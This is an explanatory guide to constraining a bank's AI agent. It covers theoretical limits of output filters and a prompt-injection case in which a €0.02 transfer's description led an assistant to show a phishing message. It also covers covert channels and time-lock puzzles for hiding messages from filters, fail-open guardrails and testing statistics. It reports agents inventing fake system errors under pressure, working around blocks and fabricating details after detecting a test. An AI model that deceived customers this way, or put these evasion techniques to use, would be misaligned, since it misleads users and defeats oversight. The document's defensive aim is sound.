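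The experiments used harmful tasks split into permitted requests, not customer data. They tested ten defences that were allowed to block at most 1% of similar harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

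Per-user limits work better where new identities are hard to get. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts less convenient. Banks already verify their customers, so one person will struggle to open twenty accounts. These checks don't stop two real people from sharing what they learn, such as two managers who compare the agent's answers about pay.

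Limits that don't depend on who is asking avoid this problem. A running total kept for each data subject counts the landlord's and the friend's questions together. A single privacy budget for all users does the same for statistics, but it runs out quickly. If 50 managers share a budget of 1 and each asks for one count, each query gets ε = 0.02, and the noise can reach 150.

For salary data, the bank can avoid most of this by not allowing open-ended queries. It can calculate one set of averages a year, test whether any combination of them isolates an employee, and let the agent quote only those figures. Managers then gain nothing by comparing answers, because they all receive the same figures. The bank still has to check each year's figures against those of earlier years, because if a team gained one member in between, comparing its averages could reveal that person's pay.

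## What cannot be decided by inspecting an output

A check on a single reply can miss a violation if the fact that makes it a violation isn't in the text. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes such a case at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme write for Blue41, a security firm that tested the bank's assistant.

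In a controlled demonstration, the attack began with a €0.02 transfer that had an instruction in its description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it retrieved that description along with the others, and the model followed the instruction. The customer then saw a phishing message that looked like a request from bunq to confirm their identity again. Such a message is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears in the bank's own app and can mention real transactions.

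Bunq had guardrails. According to Vissers and Van hamme, a filter can catch a crude injection with high confidence, but this one resembled an ordinary payment description and contained none of the usual suspicious phrases. It became dangerous only when the assistant retrieved it and wrote a reply based on it.

A check on the reply would have had a similar difficulty. "Please confirm your identity to continue" is a normal message if the bank's login system has asked for confirmation, and phishing if it hasn't. Software can check which it is by querying the login system. A bank can also forbid its assistant to make such requests at all.

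The remedies that Blue41 and bunq discussed were to give the model fewer fields written by outsiders, separate data from instructions, restrict outbound links, and monitor the assistant for unusual replies. In its post, Blue41 reports that bunq's fix worked but doesn't specify which of these remedies it included. Blue41 is describing its own work and sells behavioural monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that guardrails alone are not enough. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model that never receives the payment description can't follow an instruction in it, however well disguised.

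### Rules that one run cannot break

At bunq, the missing fact was at least in a database. Some rules depend on what the agent would have done in a different situation, which no record contains.

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Anderson's reference monitor belongs to this class, and so do most guardrails for agents. A rule must meet three conditions:

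1. Each run keeps or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

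The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the third condition because the confirmation could always come later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses this example to show the limits of a check that runs before each tool call. With a one-hour deadline, the rule would be broken at a definite time, but a check that can only block calls still couldn't make the agent send the confirmation. Ray also points out that a rule can meet all the conditions and still depend on an unreliable judge, as with a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients.

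Secrecy fails the first condition. Suppose a customer asks the invented bank's agent to raise a transfer limit, and the agent replies "No". The bank may not reveal whether a suspicious activity report exists. Whether this "No" reveals one depends on how the agent behaves in both situations:

| | Reply if a report exists | Reply if no report exists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes |
| Agent B | No | No |

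A customer who knows how agent A behaves can infer from its "No" that a report exists, while the same answer from agent B reveals nothing. If a report exists, both agents give the same reply to the same question, so a check that reads only that exchange, however intelligent, can't block A's reply and allow B's.

The bank can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as blocking every reply the agent writes after reading the report's status. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks all use such a stricter substitute. Information-flow labels work this way too and would also block agent B's harmless "No".

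### Comparing two runs

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to AI agents. It requires an agent to disclose the same things in any two runs that have the same request and the same authorised information. A single run cannot break this rule, because a violation is a difference between two runs. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore detect no violations.

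One test used a scheduling assistant that was allowed to share when its user was free, but not why the user was busy. In one run, the user was busy with an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offered slot 10. In the other, the user was busy with a confidential interview, and the assistant offered slot 11. Both offers were true and looked harmless.

Nine language models judged the assistant's actions in 30 trials each, and eight never blocked any. Kimi K2.6 did so in three trials, compared with one trial of a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time, so they weren't simply lenient. When Pandey and colleagues showed them both runs together, eight models flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17.

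Agents may not leak in this way often. Pandey and colleagues found no such leak in 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. A leak needs a cause, such as an injected instruction or a habit the model picked up in training.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies a more familiar error, in which an assistant states another customer's data. If a reply gives a plausible delivery address, nothing in it shows whose address it is. Xu proves an upper limit for any monitor that reads only the exchange:

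balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV

Balanced accuracy averages the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved, so guessing scores 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how differently clean and leaking replies are distributed. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Xu tested between six and nine models, depending on the condition, on cases where TV was 0:

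| What the monitor received | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The reply, with instructions to imagine a second run and compare | 50.4% |
| The correct value from the database, without a comparison rule | 68.2% |
| A real second run with other customers' data changed, and a comparison rule | 90.0% |
| The correct value from the database, and a comparison rule | 100% |

For an address or a balance, the bank should therefore compare the reply with the customer's own record, which ordinary code can do. A second run helps when there is no stored value to compare with, but its result is harder to interpret because a model rarely words a reply the same way twice. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested field, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

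Some failures that look like theoretical limits come from poor checks. Xu also tested replies with an obviously wrong kind of value, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, while the models scored 60.9% on average. Telling the models to check whether the value suited the field closed most of the gap.

The bank can also prevent the leak without detecting it. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times and replaces secret inputs with default values in the runs that aren't allowed to use them. The bank could run its agent once for compliance staff, with the report's actual status, and once for the customer, with the status always set to "none". The customer's reply then can't depend directly on the status. If only the customer needs an answer, the first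 run is unnecessary, and the method amounts to withholding the status from the agent. Either way, the bank must remove other traces of the report, such as an account flag that staff add only after filing one.

### Why no filter can judge every meaning

A perfect filter can be impossible even if the output contains everything needed to judge it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments for this, both about models that may write almost anything.

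First, no filter can always tell whether a program written by a language model would ever email an account record. Suppose one could. Someone could take any program that sends no email and add a final instruction to send a record. The new program would send the record only if the original finished, so the filter could be used to tell whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer that question for every program. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues use, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

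The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also matters little to a bank whose agent writes only messages. If the agent writes code, the bank can run that code in isolation and control each action it attempts, without predicting them all from the text.

Their second argument covers outputs of limited length and rests on three assumptions:

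- The model can encode its output in any way the user requests.
- The user may know how to decode the result when the filter does not.
- An encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

If the user can decode outputs, any harmless sentence could stand for a forbidden one in some code. The filter can't detect which codes the user has, so it must either permit every output or forbid every output.

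The third assumption matters most, because it makes the verdict depend on what the recipient knows. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) instead defines a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. It proves that, for a model that can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that stops every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

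A length limit makes the number of possible texts finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a list with a verdict for each text. Nobody could compile that list by hand, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces.

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of traffic, some filter blocks every forbidden text and only an arbitrarily small share of permitted ones. The filter approves a finite list of common permitted texts and blocks everything else, much like a very large set of templates. Someone still has to judge correctly that each text on the list is permitted.

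These proofs also rely on the policy being precise, but the bank's rule against hinting at a suspicious activity report is vague. For most bank rules, such vagueness will cause problems long before undecidability does.

### Filters that would take too long

A perfect filter could also exist but be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs such cases using time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to seal but take a long, fixed amount of computation to open, even with many computers working in parallel.

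Their main result concerns filters on prompts. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter does not, so the filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The argument requires the filter to be much weaker than the model it protects, as many guard models are.

The result for outputs also covers filters that run for longer than the model. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Ball and colleagues describe an altered model that replaces the random numbers with a message sealed in a puzzle. The sealed message looks random, so a filter can't tell the altered model's text from normal text unless it solves the puzzle, which takes longer than any efficient filter can run.

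This proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that the harm depends on the hidden message, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult whatever determines the harm. At a bank, the harm might come from an accomplice who receives the text and spends days solving the puzzle. But the attacker would first have to tamper with the model, or find another way to make it hide such messages in its output.

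Ball and colleagues prove that some models exist which no efficient filter can make safe. They do not establish whether a bank's model is one of them, or how often a filter fails on ordinary text, so their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot achieve safety goes further than their proof. They concede that their models may behave in contrived ways, but fairly warn that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones: in 2016, an attacker used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts.

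### Signals in permitted outputs

Restricting the agent to a few approved forms avoids most of these problems, because people can judge every form in advance. *Position* (2024), the later conference version of the paper by Glukhov and colleagues, presents restrictions on form as a way to get guarantees. However, the agent's choice among approved forms can still carry information.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the maximum information per message as log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits, where |*D*| is the number of permitted outputs and the 1 accounts for a refusal, which is also visible. With the bank's forty templates, each message can carry up to 5.4 bits, so four messages are enough to encode any of the million possible balances below $10,000 (40⁴ = 2,560,000). A balance leaks this way only if the model has read it, something has made the model use a code, and an outsider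 who knows the code sees the messages.

Even two permitted outputs are enough if the attacker can ask repeatedly, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, since each reply can carry one bit. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists other signals that remain:

- the time between an agent's calls
- the length of a legitimate output
- whether the agent makes a call at all
- which of several valid summaries, phrasings or orderings it chooses

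The design reduces these signals by releasing requests at fixed times, padding outputs to standard sizes and limiting their number, with no claim that this eliminates them. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) likewise measures how much hidden information could still get past its monitor.

These limits protect large secrets better than small ones. If the bank allows five template messages a day, an attacker can extract at most about 27 bits a day. At that rate, a 500-character account record, stored at 8 bits per character, would take about five months to extract. The balance needs only 20 bits, so it could leak on the first day, and a single message could reveal whether a suspicious activity report exists, because that takes only one bit.

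For small secrets, it is better not to let the model choose among permitted alternatives. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends choosing by a fixed rule that a separate program can verify. At the bank, ordinary code can use the reason code in the payment record to select the template. The customer then learns only what the reason code reveals, provided the model doesn't control the timing or any other part of the message.

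### What imperfect filters are still good for

These results mostly concern the worst case, but most disclosures are accidents. The agent that pasted a customer's risk rating into a refund reply did not encode or disguise the rating, so an exact check would have caught it. The theorems are not a reason to omit such a check.

Filters also make attacks take more work. An attacker who can't use a crude injection has to write a better one and probably test several versions, and each failed attempt gives the bank a chance to notice. This helps less if the attacker can practise on a copy of the filter, or if one success can do serious damage.

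Some rules can avoid these limits entirely if the bank writes them about actions instead of meaning. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop each one. Such a monitor can enforce "Never email an address that isn't on file", but "Never send an email that hints at a report" would require it to judge the text before the email is sent. Similarly, in the bunq case, it is hard to recognise every phishing message, but a program can remove every link that isn't on an approved list.

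For the remaining rules, a low average error rate is little evidence of how well the filter stops attackers, because they choose the cases where it fails. Amer and colleagues put the minimum expected loss per use at α · σ · λ, where α is the share of uses by an attacker, σ the attacker's chance of success, and λ the smallest loss from a success. Suppose one in 10,000 of the bank's million chats comes from an attacker, half of these attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $2,000. The expected loss is at least $100,000, even if the filter makes no mistakes in the other 999,900 chats. The bank therefore needs to set one tolerated error rate for ordinary traffic and another for a stated kind of attacker.

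## What to do when a check fires

When a check stops a draft, the customer still needs an answer. The program can block the message, mask part of it, have the model write another, send a template, hold the draft for a person to approve, or end the session. The choice depends mainly on whether an acceptable version of the message exists.

| Response | Best suited to | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
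| Block | Recipient rules, such as an email to an address not on file | The message never arrives |
| Mask | Form rules, such as card digits | Little, unless the customer needs the hidden part |
| Regenerate | Meaning rules where new wording would fix the draft, such as a promise of returns | A few seconds' wait |
| Substitute a template | Meaning rules where one bad sentence may break the law, such as a hint about a suspicious activity report | A less specific answer |
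| Hold for human approval | Doubtful verdicts, and actions that nobody can undo | Minutes or hours of waiting |
| End the session | Repeated attempts, signs of prompt injection, a used-up cumulative limit | Starting again or phoning the bank |

Masking works badly for rules about meaning. AWS's filter replaces a masked value with its type, such as `{NAME}`, which is usually harmless. But if a program replaced the words "suspicious activity report" with `{REPORT}`, the label would reveal almost as much as the words.

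Each time the model regenerates a blocked reply, the classifier has another chance to miss a violation. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of promises about investment returns, and an insistent customer gets the model to write one in every draft. If the program allows three retries and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that one of the new drafts gets through is 27% (1 − 0.9³). It is safer to allow one retry and then send a template.

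Human approval is too slow to use for every alarm. The guard in the earlier example raised 10,890 alarms per million messages, most of them false, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 363 hours. If no reviewer answers in time, the program should keep the message blocked.

### When the check itself breaks

Some commercial filters fail open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as of October 2024, a request to one of its hosted OpenAI models still completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The program receives the usual success code, and the only sign that filtering failed is an error message in a separate field.

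If the filter returned no verdict on 0.1% of the bank's million messages, a program that only looks for a "blocked" verdict would release all 1,000 unchecked. The program should instead release only messages with a "passed" verdict. This also protects against an attacker who slows the filter down, for instance by sending a very long message.

Failing closed can leave every customer without an answer during an outage. The bank can limit this by failing closed separately for each rule. If only the classifier for investment advice is down, the agent can still explain how to change a PIN. It can also keep sending templates, whose wording compliance has already approved, as long as the exact checks on the inserted values still work.

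### When blocking does harm

Suppose a customer is about to send $5,000 to a fraudster, and the agent drafts "This payment looks like a scam." The classifier misclassifies the warning as a hint about a suspicious activity report, the program blocks the message, and the customer sends the money. In a hospital, a filter for self-harm content might delete "Patient denies suicidal thoughts" from a doctor's notes, so the next doctor would not know that anyone had asked.

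For messages like these, the bank has to decide in advance what will replace a blocked draft. It can send an approved scam warning and hold the payment until the customer responds. Blocking the warning but letting the payment through would be the worst combination, because the payment may be impossible to reverse.

The law also requires some disclosures, such as the Regulation S-P notice after unauthorized access to customers' data. An ordinary program should send these from approved text and confirm delivery, so that neither the agent's wording nor a classifier's mistake can stop them.

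### Refusals that disclose

If the agent declines to discuss an account only when a suspicious activity report exists, the customer can infer the report from the refusal. Mistakenly refusing a few other customers does little to hide it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 customers is the subject of a report, and the agent refuses all of them and 1 in 1,000 of the other customers. A customer who is refused then has about a 50% chance of being the subject of a report, up from 0.1%.

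In general, a refusal multiplies the odds that a report exists by

P(refusal | report) / P(refusal | no report)

In this example, the ratio is 1,000. The refusal reveals nothing only if the two rates are equal, which makes the ratio 1.

A bank must also keep confidential the fact that it has not reported a customer, because disclosing this can reveal which other customers it has reported. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) gives the example of someone suing a bank who demands documents on companies A, B and C that show the bank's decisions about filing reports. The bank has reported only A. If it hands over the documents on B and C but neither confirms nor denies a report on A, it may have revealed that one exists. FINRA's *Confidentiality Requirements for Suspicious Activity Reports* likewise forbids parties in FINRA arbitrations to disclose that no report exists.

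The agent therefore needs one reply for everyone who asks about a report, for example:

> I can't tell any customer whether the bank has made a report to the authorities. This answer doesn't depend on your account. I can go through your recent payments with you or connect you to a member of staff.

The second sentence has to be true, so the program should choose the reply from the customer's question alone, before it looks up the account. What happens before and after the reply must also be the same whether or not the customer has been reported. If only reported customers wait ten seconds longer or get an automatic transfer to a specialist, the delay or the transfer reveals the report. If the bank's lawyers decide that the reply must cite the regulation, it should cite it for every customer who asks.

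AWS's guardrail lets the operator write one message for blocked questions and another for blocked answers. If the two messages differ, a customer could learn from them that the question was acceptable but something in the answer was not. AWS provides a checkbox that applies the same message to both, and the bank should tick it for this topic.

The agent should not give the uniform reply to every question about the account. According to FinCEN, ordinary business records such as account statements are not confidential under this rule, even if someone who knows the reporting requirements could infer from them that the bank probably filed a report. So the agent can still explain which payment the bank stopped and when.

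### Agents that invented their excuses

Customers who are refused often ask why, and an agent with no permitted reason to give may make one up. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, June 2026), a J.P. Morgan study, describes a case from an early deployment test. A banking agent running on GPT-4o would not show billing information until the user supplied a one-time password. When the user threatened that the connection to the model would "die", the agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error message, though no such error had occurred. It resumed normally once the user offered the password.

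Rodríguez and colleagues then studied the behaviour in controlled tests, again using only GPT-4o. The agent played a bank employee, and a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Software blocked the step the customer wanted, such as viewing a bill. The tests had nine levels of pressure, from 0 to 8, which gradually removed the agent's truthful ways to respond. At level 5, for example, the agent no longer had the billing data and could not step out of its role. At level 7, it could not retract anything it had said.

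The team counted no inventions in 420 turns at levels 0 to 4, although it describes a borderline case at level 4. It then ran eight longer sessions of 60 turns each:

| | Level 5 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an invented obstacle | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Turns with an invented obstacle | 14 of 240 | 71 of 240 |
| First invention, where there was one | Turns 25 to 32 | Turns 11 to 17 |

In one case, the agent blamed a slow "hand-off" between the customer record system and a billing module, but its prompt described only a customer record screen that was still loading.

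The lower levels were not safe either. In 360 turns at levels 0 to 3, the agent disclosed data from its context 62 times, which is partly how it avoided inventing excuses. A bank should remove that data from the context, which prevents these leaks but leaves the agent with one less way to answer.

These figures probably overstate how often a bank's customers would hear an invented excuse. The instructions at levels 2 and 3 permitted plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of evasion, and level 7 supplied examples. Few customers continue for 60 turns, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But many firms give an agent a fixed persona, restrict its data and discourage it from sending customers elsewhere. Under those conditions, a routine database failure can lead the agent to invent an excuse.

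Correcting an agent after it has invented something may not work. Rodríguez and colleagues added the true balance to the agent's context at different points in six trials. The agent used the balance when it had not yet invented anything. After one turn in which it had invented something, it acknowledged the balance but still blamed the system. In the four trials with two or more such turns, it ignored the balance. This is weak evidence because each condition had only one trial, but restarting the agent with a clean context seems safer than trying to correct it.

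An agent can obey all its rules only if at least one reply satisfies every one of them. Suppose a bank's agent must help a customer with a bill, but may not see the bill, explain why it can't, or refer the customer to anyone else. No truthful reply satisfies all four rules. The bank can fix this by choosing one truthful reply and changing any rule that forbids it.

Rodríguez and colleagues suggest replying, "Due to internal constraints, I am unable to proceed with this request." A bank might prefer "I can't help with that in this chat, but you can call the number on your card." The bank's reply is true whether the cause is a missing password, a broken database or a disclosure limit, and it doesn't reveal which. "We're having technical problems" would be a lie if the cause were a missing password or a disclosure limit.

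The study did not test this remedy. It reports that an agent playing a compliance officer invented nothing at level 5, because phrases such as "I am not authorised to comment" let it decline truthfully. However, the appendix includes an invented excuse from the same role at that level, so this is weak evidence for the remedy.

The program can send the fixed reply itself, without asking the model to explain the block. This avoids another risk, which Rodríguez and colleagues suspect but have not tested: a model that gets back its rejected draft with the reason it failed may write an excuse tailored to pass the check. For the agent's other replies, software can compare claims of technical trouble with the system's records, and flag a claimed "billing timeout" if the billing query succeeded.

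### Making a block hold

An agent may also try to get around a block. In most of the unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October 2026, its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

A block should apply to every channel. If the program refuses to email Ana's savings balance to Ben, it should also refuse to save the balance in a file he can open or pass it to another agent that writes to him. To do this, the program records which data it refused to release and to whom, and every enforcement point checks that record. Labels on the data help because the agent may word the balance differently on its next attempt.

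The system should also end the blocked attempt or escalate it to a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A bank doesn't need to react this strongly to every alarm. If the agent guesses an email address, the program can block the email and supply the address on file. If the agent then tries to send the same data to the guessed address by another route, the program should end the task and alert staff.

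To end a task, the program has to close the chat window, cancel the agent's pending calls and scheduled jobs, revoke its access token, and quarantine anything it saved to memory during the session. Otherwise an injected instruction could restart the attempt the next day. The customer should get the fixed reply and a way to reach a person, since text an attacker put in a payment reference may have caused the problem.

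### What to log

Staff need enough information to reconstruct each decision. A useful log entry contains the time, session, channel and intended recipient, the rule and its version, the verdict or score, the response, and any reviewer's decision. The log should also record checks that timed out or broke, because otherwise staff can't tell them apart from checks that ran and found nothing.

The log entry rarely needs to include the protected value. From an entry such as "Full card number, customer record 4417, field 3", an investigator can find the number without the log containing a copy. If staff need to know whether the agent tried to release the same value twice, the log can store a hash of the value made with a secret key, as the card standard requires for card numbers.

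Logs easily become a second store of the data the checks protect, for example if the bank saves the unmasked diagnostic output of AWS's filter. AWS offers a separate tool for masking logs, but the bank has to set it up.

Some investigations require the full draft, particularly when a classifier may have been wrong. The bank can encrypt these drafts, store them apart from the main log, restrict who may open them and delete them after a short period, such as 30 days. A log entry recording that a draft would have revealed a suspicious activity report needs the same restrictions, even if it omits the draft, because the entry itself may reveal the report.

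### Rules that pull against deletion

If the bank also runs a US brokerage, the brokerage cannot simply delete its agent's messages. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires brokers to keep, for at least three years, the business communications they receive, copies of those they send and any approvals of them. For the first two years, they must keep these records in an easily accessible place.

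The SEC requires brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can erase or overwrite, or with a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The SEC says the audit-trail option lets many brokers use their existing record systems. But the trail must allow the firm to re-create the original, so deleting a record from everyday view doesn't get rid of its contents.

This makes it important to mask data before sending a message. If the agent sends only the last four digits of a card number, the brokerage has to keep only those digits. If the agent sends the full number and staff mask the archived copy later, the brokerage must still be able to recover the full number.

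When a customer types a card number into the chat, the brokerage must keep the original message, but the card standard requires stored card numbers to be unreadable. Encrypting the original and showing staff a masked copy probably satisfies both rules, but the firm's lawyers should confirm this.

It is less clear whether the firm must keep blocked drafts. The three-year requirement probably doesn't cover a draft that the program discards, because the firm never sent it. It might cover a draft that goes to a human reviewer, because the rule includes internal communications. The firm should settle this before it sets a 30-day deletion period.

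If a disclosure gets out, the brokerage must keep its records of any unauthorized access to customer information for three years, along with its reasons for notifying customers or not. It must also keep each version of its compliance manuals until three years after it stops using that version. If the disclosure limits are part of such a manual, investigators can look up the wording of a rule on the day it blocked a message.

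## Testing the constraints before and after release

The bank can't tell from its guardrail's log how many violations got through, because the log records a missed violation the same way as a permitted message. The bank therefore has to test the agent before release on cases whose correct outcome it already knows, and after release it also has to search the messages that passed for violations.

### The test procedure

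1. Write cases for each rule on every channel where the rule applies, starting from the examples the compliance department has already judged. For the card rule, these might include a number with unusual spacing, a number spelled out in words and a number in a hidden spreadsheet column. Some rules need pairs of cases. To test whether refusals reveal a suspicious activity report, the bank can create two invented customers who differ only in whether a report exists, ask the same questions about both, and compare the replies, the delays and any transfers to staff.
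2. Add ordinary requests that the checks must not block. Most should come from real traffic, with personal details replaced. The rest should resemble violations, such as "I can't promise that the fund will rise", or an order number that passes the Luhn test. Without such cases, a guardrail that blocked everything would get a perfect score.
3. Run realistic tasks from start to finish. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology authority, recommends testing the whole workflow in an environment close to the real one, including whether the agent calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. The bank can use a copy of its systems filled with invented customers. It should include the irrelevant notes and old records that a real database contains, because the agent has to leave those out of its messages.
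4. Ask experts to break the rules. Compliance officers know which hints would reveal a report, and security testers are better at finding routes around a check.
5. Repeat the tests after every change of model, prompt, tool or policy. A prompt edit that makes the agent friendlier may also make it promise more. The automated cases can run after each change, while the bank might reserve the experts for larger ones, such as a new model or channel. It should also run the automated cases on a schedule, in case a supplier changes something without notice.

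The bank should set some cases aside for the final test, because results on the cases it used to tune its classifier would overstate how well the classifier works on new messages. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when firms can rely on agents, chose its thresholds on one set of cases and froze them before scoring 375 others.

In multi-step tests, a second language model often plays the customer, and its mistakes can invalidate the result. In one of Baek and colleagues' flight-booking runs, the agent said it couldn't verify a reservation, and the simulated customer then confirmed one that didn't exist. Agents can also detect that they are in a test. In another run, the agent concluded it was in a demo because the booking site wouldn't open, and it made up the reservation details. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, raise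 the suspicion that models that detect a test behave differently in real use. Someone at the bank should therefore read a sample of the transcripts before anyone relies on the totals.

### How to score a run

Testers should score each run separately for whether the agent did the job and whether it kept to the limits, as in the Singapore–Korea evaluation. The score for keeping to the limits should cover only runs in which the agent reached the risky step.

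Suppose the bank runs the failed-payment task 200 times. The agent sends the email in 160 runs, and eight of those emails contain the customer's home address. The leak rate is 8 out of 160, or 5%. Dividing by all 200 runs would give 4%, and would make an agent look safer just for sending fewer emails. The bank should report the 40 runs without an email next to the leak rate, since they don't show what the agent would have written.

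There can be many such cases. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, one agent never reached the relevant step for 67 of 350 safety questions. Automated scorers can also mishandle these cases. A model that scored the runs once credited an agent with protecting secrets in documents the agent hadn't opened, but the human reviewer thought the question should not apply.

The scorer also has to read the arguments of every tool call, because an agent may misreport what it sent, as in the refund task. Ordinary code can score structured arguments, such as recipients and amounts, and people or a model can judge the free text.

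The bank should run the same cases with the guardrail switched off in the test environment. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences against prompt injection, a fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any guardrail added to that model would have looked excellent. If the bank's agent writes no forbidden drafts during a test, the bank has to feed the checks prepared violations to measure their recall.

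The bank also has to define what counts as a failure before the test starts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates failure rates under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful replies, while the broadest also counts non-refusals and gibberish. The bank's doubtful cases might include a reply that gives a street name without the house number. If staff decide such cases after seeing the results, they will be tempted to decide in the agent's favour.

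### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

Suppose the bank runs 3,000 independent trials and finds no violations. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 0.1%. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) puts the minimum for a 0.1% bound at about 2,995 cases. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million messages.

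| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Many published tests are too small to find rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts. StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests, would miss the problem 73% of the time. Even the largest set the paper reviews, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%.

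A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. After fixing that failure, the bank needs to test on new cases to get back to 0.1%, because it has now fitted the system to the old ones.

Ordinary messages are also an inefficient way to test a classifier. If one message in 1,000 promises an investment return, as in the earlier base-rate calculation, 3,000 messages contain only about three promises. The bank would learn more from 300 test messages written to contain such promises. If the classifier catches all 300, the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, so on average no more than about ten of the 1,000 promises in a million messages would get through. This holds only if the test promises resemble the ones the agent makes in use.

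### When the bound does not hold

Asking 30 questions 100 times each also produces 3,000 trials, but they aren't independent. If failures depend mainly on the question, the bank has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the bound is about 9.5%. The repeats are still useful because they can reveal questions that the agent fails only occasionally. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds a similar problem in AI developers' published safety results, some of which count repeated attempts at the same task. It adds that readers can't tell whether a reported 0% means zero failures unless the developer gives the number of trials or explains the rounding.

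The trials must also be a random sample of the traffic the agent will handle. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials concern investments, the bound for investment questions is about 4.9%. If the bank later launches a new fund, or many customers start writing in Spanish, the old result doesn't cover the new messages.

Attackers look for the rare messages that get past a check, so testing a guardrail against a fixed set of attacks overstates its strength. Developers can adjust the guardrail until it stops every attack in the set, but a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that people have mistaken resistance to known attacks, which these tests measure, for resistance to attackers who adapt.

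*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests in which attackers adapted to each defence. Defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break. On a selected subset, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human testers collectively succeeded every time.

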